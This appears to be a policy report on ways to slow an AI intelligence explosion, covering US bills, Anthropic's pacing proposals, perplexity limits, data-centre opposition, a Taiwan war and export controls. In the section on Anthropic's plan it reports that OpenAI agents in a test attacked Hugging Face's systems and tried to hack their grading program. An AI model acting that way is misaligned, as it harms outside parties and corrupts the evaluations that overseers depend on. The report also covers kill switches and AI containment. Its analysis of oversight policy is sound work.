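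The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation.

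An earlier federal measure has a similar weakness. In August 2026 the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release. A company could use a model for research for months before submitting it, or never release it and so never submit it.

If the accord affects an intelligence explosion, it will probably do so indirectly. Any future speed limit would need people inside the companies who can tell whether researchers are obeying it. If the outside auditors prove competent and independent, a legislature could give them that job without first building an inspectorate.

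### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The agency would monitor AI systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

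The pause would delay work on self-improving AI for a period that depends on how quickly the agency could write its rules. The ban would probably stop that work, because it covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to. An AI able to do everything an AI company's researchers do would arguably meet that definition. On a broad reading, some existing models might meet it too, and courts or the agency would have to decide which of them to destroy.

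Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban AI that recursively improves itself, and AI that rewrites its own basic goals or the mechanisms for containing it and shutting it down (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). Developers could resume such work only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had given permission. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, place independent auditors inside every frontier company and regulate advanced chips. Employees who disabled a kill switch or a containment system would face criminal penalties.

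A training licence would give the agency more control than any rule in force. The bill would let officials decide whether to stop training by refusing the licence, delay it by granting the licence late, or set a ceiling by limiting how the model may be used in research.

The ban's effect would depend largely on how the final text defines self-improvement. If it applied only to models that improve themselves with no human involvement, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each new training run. If it applied to any model that helps improve another, it would outlaw much of how AI companies already work. At Anthropic, for example, AI completed 26% of research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision.

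In July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a third, bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). This would make it practical to stop these systems later, but it would not slow research in the meantime. A company whose AI was making valuable progress without any visible accident would have little reason to use the switch.

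California's SB 27 is the state measure most similar to the rules that researchers have simulated, but its exemption for small models would let developers avoid much of the delay.

### Why Congress had not acted

Congress passed none of these bills in the autumn of 2026, despite unusually vocal alarm about AI. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed within hours. The House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign for the November elections.

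Division held Congress back more than the shortage of time did. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes splits within both parties. Some Democrats wanted a ban on superintelligence, while others preferred safety reviews or mandatory reports of catastrophic risks. Among Republicans, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against emergency action, while Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. Because AI also affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, several committees share responsibility for it, and they rarely act together.

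Trump was also opposed, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. But a strict law would still need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Even a law passed quickly could come too late if AI research is fully automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect.

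### Anthropic's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei has complained about this mismatch in speed. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In the autumn of 2026 he also proposed a way to slow AI companies down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that during a test, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

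Amodei also thinks slowing down is more useful now than in 2023, when other people first called for a pause. The 2023 models could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have had little to study. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

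His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The law would let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

The speed limit is the element that directly targets the feedback loop. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies use AI to filter data or make calculations on their chips more efficient, as they have for years. At the other end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, AI builds its successor, which builds the next, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more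 capable model can help improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

The discretion to extend the wait may matter more than its initial length. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. An agency that could extend the wait to a year once progress became very fast could come much closer to imposing a ceiling. But it would have to notice the speedup and act within weeks, and developers would presumably fight each extension.

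Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. It called this an experiment. The period is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require, and the company would presumably spend some of those days testing the model anyway. Anthropic can still use the new model immediately for safety research or other work, so staff must decide which projects count as improving capabilities.

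Parekh reports that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland expects this delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the pledges to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

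Critics already doubted Anthropic's motives before these pledges. When the company earlier suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic has since accepted burdens it could have avoided and begun working with embedded evaluators. This is some evidence of sincerity, though the concessions so far are small.

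Häggström instead objects to Amodei's goal, because he thinks AI developers have to stop rather than slow down. He compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but after the second essay he revised this to 85. Lifland also wants a pause, but he supports most of the proposed law in the meantime. He mainly disagrees with the plan to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would rather cap research compute.

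Support inside the industry extends well beyond Anthropic. In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, as Fist and Khan report in *should we pace ai self improvement*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter does not commit any company to a slower pace. But these employees run the experiments that any rule would restrict, so their help would make it much easier for regulators to detect violations.

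A federal law could also weaken existing rules if it stopped states from making their own. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but adds that liability is not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they are of little use against an acceleration that may take only months.

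### Perplexity as a speed limit

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

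Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

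A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower score is better, so a limit would be a score that no model may go below until its developer has shown that the model is safe.

Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It changes smoothly, and anyone with access to the model can calculate it with little compute. It also measures results, so better pretraining algorithms show up as lower perplexity. A limit on training compute, by contrast, becomes weaker with every improvement in algorithms, as SB 53's threshold has shown.

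Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also said that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

The first and third objections are closely connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that reached the perplexity limit could stop improving its pretraining and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead. The official score would stay the same while the model got better at AI research, the ability that drives the feedback loop.

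A company could also game the measurement without much difficulty. Training a model to be a helpful assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the company could submit the tuned version and appear further from the limit than it was. Auditors could insist on testing the untuned version on passages the company had never seen, but that would be a different system from the one doing the research.

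The scale also has no useful human reference point. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small models predicted text better than people did, so AI would have passed a limit based on human performance years ago. Companies would have to set limits by studying what models with a given score can do, and the relationship between score and ability would change with each new training method.

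Even if regulators could measure ability perfectly, limiting how capable each model may be would leave part of the loop running, because companies could still make models run on less compute. If efficiency doubled ten times while capability stayed at the limit, the same chips could run about a thousand times as many AI researchers. A limit on ability would therefore restrain an explosion most if extra copies of a model are a poor substitute for a better model. If regulators doubted this, they would also need to cap compute.

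Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only measure. It could still be useful alongside tests of research ability, because a company would find it harder to manipulate both at once. Neither Kaplan nor OpenAI's leaders have proposed a test to determine when safeguards are good enough to go past a limit, and without one the limit would rise whenever the companies agreed to raise it.

### The case against slowing down

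Opponents of strict rules argue that delaying AI harms people. Amodei wants to slow down but accepts much of this argument, writing that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The harm from a delay is roughly proportional to its length. If a waiting period postponed AI's medical advances by two months, people who died in those months might otherwise have lived, which is a serious but limited harm. A permanent ban on superintelligence could prevent some advances forever. The argument against delay also depends on the faster path going well, and the proposals exist because many of the people building AI doubt that it would.

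Governments could also abuse the power to restrict AI. An agency that licensed every large training run could favour a company with political connections or punish one that had criticised the president. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland expects disputed judgements anyway, because people know so little about assessing risk. He would still rather give the government this power than let companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits. A fixed waiting period is harder to abuse than a licence because it treats all companies alike. Amodei's version would bring back some of the risk of abuse by letting an agency lengthen the wait.

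The most influential argument in Washington against regulating AI has been competition with China. Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Amodei makes a similar argument against a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He does not think this rules out pacing, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. A two-month delay is easier to defend on these grounds than one of several years. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, but says the American lead is far too short to allow one without an agreement with China.

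## Public opposition and the supply of data centres

Congress has not limited AI research, but towns, counties and states have begun to restrict the data centres it runs in. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against data centres in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, four towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. Some of the measures in Illinois were only advisory.

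These votes affect AI research only through the supply of computing power. How much they could slow an intelligence explosion depends on how much capacity they remove and whether the explosion needs new data centres.

### Cancelled projects

Developers cancelled two American data centre projects because of local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm Heatmap Pro. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 more cancellations in the first three months of 2026, and its estimate that projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. They think political and social barriers could stop a self-sustaining acceleration "in its tracks".

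Other totals are much larger, partly because they count different things. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the same three months in *Q1 2026* (2026), but it includes projects that opponents only delayed. By November, local opposition had "accompanied" at least $260 billion of cancellations that year, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). Some of those projects might have failed anyway, for lack of power or tenants.

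Delays are more common than cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate was tracking only nine cancelled projects, while more than a quarter of the 110 due to open in 2025 had been delayed. Shortages of power and equipment, which are technical frictions, caused some of the delays.

Public opposition can stop a data centre, but it doesn't always. In July 2026 Quality Technology Services abandoned a 2,100-acre development near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks (Fortune, 2026).

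### State moratoria

In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order suspends state environmental permits for one year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. The state had almost no data centres at the time, but projects totalling nearly 12 gigawatts had asked for a grid connection, according to *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (Izaguirre, 2026). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

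Maine's legislature had voted earlier in the year to bar permits until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings. By July, legislators in 14 states other than New York had considered bans or delays, and S&P Global reports that six of those bills had failed.

Texas matters far more, because it may have nearly 30% of American data centre capacity by 2028. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, used to court developers. In August 2026 he halted approvals until the state had audited every project seeking a grid connection (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). In September he extended the halt to environmental permits. About 300 large projects could face delays, but the August order did not cover many others (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center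 approvals*, 2026).

Texas governor Greg Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a full moratorium on data centre construction. *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that new governors in Ohio and Georgia also campaigned on pauses. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states that now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause.

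Thomas expects these moratoriums to be temporary, since most candidates said one would last only until their state had written new rules. The governors will also need legislators' help to write those rules, and Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio. Georgia may move faster, because Democrats also won a majority on the commission that sets the main utility's terms for supplying data centres.

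### What opponents object to

Most of the reasons voters give are local. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, land, noise and pressure on the local grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the economic impact of AI. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) lists the fear that AI will eliminate jobs, alongside energy bills, noise and water. Fear of job losses is therefore one motive, but there is little sign that it is the main one.

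Polls show broad opposition. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* reports a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. In October 2026, 71% of Ohioans polled by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

A poll for Heatmap in May 2026 asked 4,118 registered voters about the causes of higher electricity prices. Among people aged 18 to 34, 67% put the strongest blame on data centres, compared with 44% of those over 65, who were more inclined to blame an ageing grid. Young people were also the most opposed to data centres. They may also have the most to fear from AI in the job market, but a question about electricity prices can't show whether that influenced them.

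These polls measure attitudes to data centres, not to the speed of AI research. Someone who wants to ban new data centres in Ohio may be happy for a company to build them in Nevada and train a better model there.

Companies can address many local objections by spending money. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro now reserves faster permits and a tax exemption for projects that meet certain standards (Levy, 2026, *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics*). These require developers to plan to pay the full cost of their electricity, limit their water use and consult the community. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, would lift her moratorium for developers who accept similar conditions and use union labour.

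Such conditions raise the price of computing power but do not cap its supply. If voters mainly feared AI itself, cheaper electricity would not win them over, and their opposition would be much harder to buy off.

### The losses in proportion

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). The $85 billion of cancellations reported by The Economist is about $28 billion a year, which is 7% of the four companies' 2025 spending and less than 4% of the $740 billion.

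Comparing the $260 billion figure with the 2026 plans, of which it would be 35%, is misleading because a project's announced value covers several years of spending and some developers would never have raised the money. Shapiro complained of "speculative proposals" swamping his state.

More than 300 local bans had delayed only three US projects, according to Tom's Hardware (*300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Many towns had probably banned data centres nobody was planning to build there. The electrical capacity delayed is therefore a better measure of the opposition's effect than the number of bans. After the November elections, the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that about five gigawatts of capacity could open a year late (EconoTimes, *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*, 2026).

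| US data centre capacity | Gigawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Held up by local bans | 2.3 | Tom's Hardware |
| Cancelled in 2025 after local opposition | At least 4.7 | Gizmodo |
| Likely to open in 2029 instead of 2028 | About 5 | EconoTimes |
| Expected to open in 2027 | 38 | Tom's Hardware |
| Under construction | 56.7 | Thomas |
| Planned in the nine states whose governors back a pause | 158.6 | Thomas |

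The 158.6 gigawatts in the last row is 41% of the national pipeline, so the total is nearly 390 gigawatts. Developers are unlikely to build most of it. Gizmodo quotes a BloombergNEF forecast that American data centres' power demand will be 106 gigawatts in 2035. Even twice that demand would be only a little over half the pipeline.

The 2.3 gigawatts held up by local bans is 6% of what developers expect to open in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. By a rough calculation, growth at that rate would make up a 6% loss of the whole world's capacity in less than three weeks and a 40% loss in about five months.

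A lasting shortage would slow AI progress more than a one-time loss. If the doubling time rose from seven months to ten, three years' worth of growth would take more than four years. Such a shortage would occur only if states kept blocking projects after writing their new rules and developers could not build elsewhere.

### Whether projects move elsewhere

Developers whose projects are cancelled may build the same capacity elsewhere, so a count of cancellations doesn't show how much capacity was lost. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, which supports restrictions, warns that developers may respond to a local or state ban by targeting neighbouring states with weaker protections. Many developers do seem to have found somewhere to build. In the main North American markets, capacity under construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, 25% above a year earlier, even as cancellations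 rose.

But there is little spare capacity to replace a blocked project. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, a summary of figures from the property firm CBRE, reports that only 1.4% of capacity in those markets was vacant and that customers had already leased 80% of what was under construction. A company that loses a site can't easily rent an empty building, so moving delays it even when another state welcomes the project.

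Developers also find it harder to move when many states act at once. Texas was an obvious alternative for those leaving stricter states, until it halted approvals. In Virginia, another major market, legislators have filed moratorium bills for the January session, according to Henrico Citizen's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*. Still, based on Thomas's figures, about 41% of the pipeline is outside the states whose governors want a pause or tougher rules. That is roughly four times what developers expect to open in 2027.

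Companies could also build abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centres in different countries and finds that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. If that is right, a year's delay in Texas would do more to push projects overseas than a higher electricity bill.

### Staff who leave

Some opponents work inside the AI companies and can stop working for them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, and by early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. That month the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging others to do the same.

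Staff departures would probably have little direct effect on research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the effect depends on the share of research spending that goes on salaries. If that share is 20% and a tenth of the staff leave, research effort falls by about 2%. The share should shrink as AI takes over more of the work, and once AI does all the research, even a mass walkout would not slow the software loop.

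Just before full automation, though, AI might do everything except choose research directions, and all the other work would then depend on the few people who chose them. People were still closely involved in most of Anthropic's research in August 2026. A large, coordinated departure in 2027, unlike a handful of resignations, might therefore delay full automation, especially if rivals did not hire the people who left.

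Resignations could also speed a company up, because people who leave over safety are the ones most likely to object to a reckless plan or report a broken rule. Coxon's departure probably mattered more for the publicity than for the lost labour, since several chief executives called for slower development soon afterwards.

### Which explosions opposition can reach

Local opposition would barely affect a software explosion, because it would run on chips that companies have already installed. The bank Nomura expects opposition to have little effect on data centres due in 2027 and more on those planned for 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026). The proposed Texas moratorium would reportedly exempt projects under construction. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect,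 most of the pauses would also take effect too late to delay it.

A company that ran short of computing power could still protect its research by serving fewer customers. Its revenue would fall first, and its research would suffer only later, when it had less money for chips. If automation took until 2029 or 2030, that effect on research could delay the start of a software explosion but would not stop one.

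An AI-technology explosion needs new chips but not necessarily new data centres. Operators could replace old chips with ones that do more work for the same electricity, and a moratorium on construction would not prevent that. Local opposition would limit how many chips could run at once, which might limit how fast the explosion goes, but better chip designs would keep increasing what each site could do.

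A full-stack explosion is highly vulnerable to public opposition, because it needs years of new construction and opponents would have several elections in which to organise. State officials already have some of the powers needed to delay or block that construction. For example, many developers plan to avoid the queue for grid connections by building their own gas plants, but Thomas points out that each plant needs an air permit, which a new governor's officials could delay or refuse. Opposition in the United States could therefore stop a full-stack explosion there without stopping one in a country that welcomed the construction.

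Opposition to data centres could slow a software explosion indirectly, if politicians who won votes by attacking data centres went on to restrict AI research. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his successful Senate campaign in Ohio. But a law that made developers pay for their own electricity would satisfy many of the same voters without restricting the research.

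## War, sabotage and export controls

Town councils can delay a data centre for a year or more, but a war can destroy one overnight, cut off its chip supply or scare away its investors. Governments can also use export controls to keep chips from a rival, and some strategists expect them to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects. But conflict also gives governments a reason to hurry, and some of the fastest research programmes in history took place during wars.

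### The dependence on Taiwan

Most frontier AI chips come from one company, TSMC, in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. TSMC earned 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026). In April 2024, the US Department of Commerce put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, at more than 90%. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) reports that TSMC's operations in Taiwan handle nearly all leading-edge manufacturing and packaging. Two of the three main makers of memory chips are in South Korea, which a war in the region would also hurt.

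Other countries could not replace Taiwan's factories quickly. An advanced chip factory costs more than $20 billion and takes three to five years to start working, according to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. That assumes skilled workers, materials and equipment are available. After a war, many countries would be ordering the same specialised equipment at once, so the wait could be longer.

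TSMC is expanding in Arizona and plans another large investment there (Deutscher's *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026)). But Taiwan's government wants to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)). TSMC plans 16 more factories in Taiwan, and the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expects American capacity to remain well below the island's (ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026)). He has political reasons to say so, but the construction plans support his forecast.

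If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it more than triples in a year. Suppose the loss of Taiwan in a war removed 90% of chip production, and the remaining 10% stayed constant. By a rough calculation, capacity would then grow by only about 12% in the first year. After four years it would be about 1.5 times its original size, instead of more than 100 times.

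The actual loss would be smaller if factories elsewhere expanded, and growth might not have continued at the present rate for four more years even without a war. AI progress could still slow greatly if software progress cannot accelerate without more computing power. If AI time horizons slowed in proportion to computing power, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, they would grow at about a tenth of their normal pace in the first year of such a war.

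A blockade could stop Taiwan's factories without damaging them. The island gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas, which arrives by ship, and TSMC uses about 8% of the island's electricity. The factories could restart when the blockade ended, so the delay would probably be shorter than after an invasion that destroyed them.

A war over Taiwan would also reduce the money available for AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reports an estimate that it would cut first-year economic output by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea. Stock markets, which depend heavily on hopes for AI, could crash. Investors finance most of AI companies' spending, so a crash could slow the construction of new data centres even in countries far from the fighting.

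American officials think China is unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) attributes this to delays in China's military preparations and to Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. The risk could rise after 2028 if Taiwan's governing party, which favours independence, wins again.

In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 12% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2028 (casens, 2022). A month later, in a related forecast on the same page, they gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035. These figures are more than a year old, and 90 people contributed to the blockade forecast, but they suggest that a blockade, which would be less destructive than an invasion, is much more likely.

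### Research on chips already installed

AI companies would keep their existing chips if they lost their supply from Taiwan. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI can do expert-level research at about today's running costs. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. A developer that lost nine tenths of its chips could still run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands.

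Those researchers and their experiments would have to share the remaining chips. As with a freeze on new chips, a software explosion could continue through a war over Taiwan only if small experiments were informative enough. Chips also fail over time, but a developer would lose few of them during an explosion that lasted a year and a half.

The armed forces might claim some of the installed chips for intelligence work or weapons. A government at war could instead take chips from ordinary customers to give AI researchers more. Its choice would depend on whether it expected AI research to produce useful results before the war ended.

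Losing Taiwan in a war could delay the full automation of AI research by years, but if the research were already fully automated, the loss would have much less effect on a software explosion.

The other two kinds of explosion would need new chips. Davidson and colleagues expect an AI-technology explosion to involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, because the chip supply chain runs through all of them. A war in East Asia could interrupt the supply chain in three of those countries at once, and better chip designs would be of little use until somebody could manufacture them.

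### What the war with Iran did to AI

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 tested several of these routes on a smaller scale. In early March, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). AWS is Amazon's cloud business. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

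The Iranian strikes on AWS data centers damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months after the strikes, AWS's Bahrain region was still effectively offline and the company could not recover data in one of its three UAE zones. Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

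Six months is a long time in AI, but most AWS customers were running again in other regions much sooner. Epoch AI notes that the sites Iran hit were not AI data centres. A company that lost one of its few very large AI sites might not find enough free chips elsewhere, so its research could suffer more than an ordinary website would.

The Gulf is also too small a part of the industry for its losses to delay AI much. A writer for Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. If the world lost a tenth of its capacity, growth at the current rate would replace it in just over a month. Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre site being built for OpenAI that would use more than a gigawatt at first and eventually five. Even if no drone hits it, the threat could persuade companies to build elsewhere.

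The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

Chip factories could afford the higher prices. Electricity cost TSMC less than 3% of its revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. Chipmakers use roughly a quarter of the world's helium and two thirds was still on sale, so they could get enough if they could outbid hospitals and laboratories. Material shortages therefore do little to slow such a profitable industry unless a material runs out almost completely.

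Epoch AI considered the loss of Gulf investment the war's most important direct effect. The region puts tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while worldwide capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. In April, Epoch AI expected little effect on the overall growth of computing power unless the war escalated dramatically. A record amount of data centre capacity was under construction in North America in the first half of 2026, which fits that forecast.

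### Export controls as a natural experiment

American controls on chip exports to China are the closest thing to an experiment in slowing AI by limiting computing power, because they restrict Chinese developers while comparable developers elsewhere continue to buy the best chips.

Export controls appear to have left China with a large gap in hardware. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Huawei's site has about 7% of the computing capacity, which puts it about 27 months behind, given a doubling time of seven months. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

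Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than the hardware gap would suggest. Many of the best open models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If only computing power mattered, Chinese models should be years behind.

That is not strong evidence that better software can replace chips, because Chinese developers had other ways round the controls. They rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China and used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. One American official called distillation the main reason that Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). A developer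 at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so a chip shortage might slow it more than it has slowed China's developers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes it easier to measure how much export controls slow Chinese AI development. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

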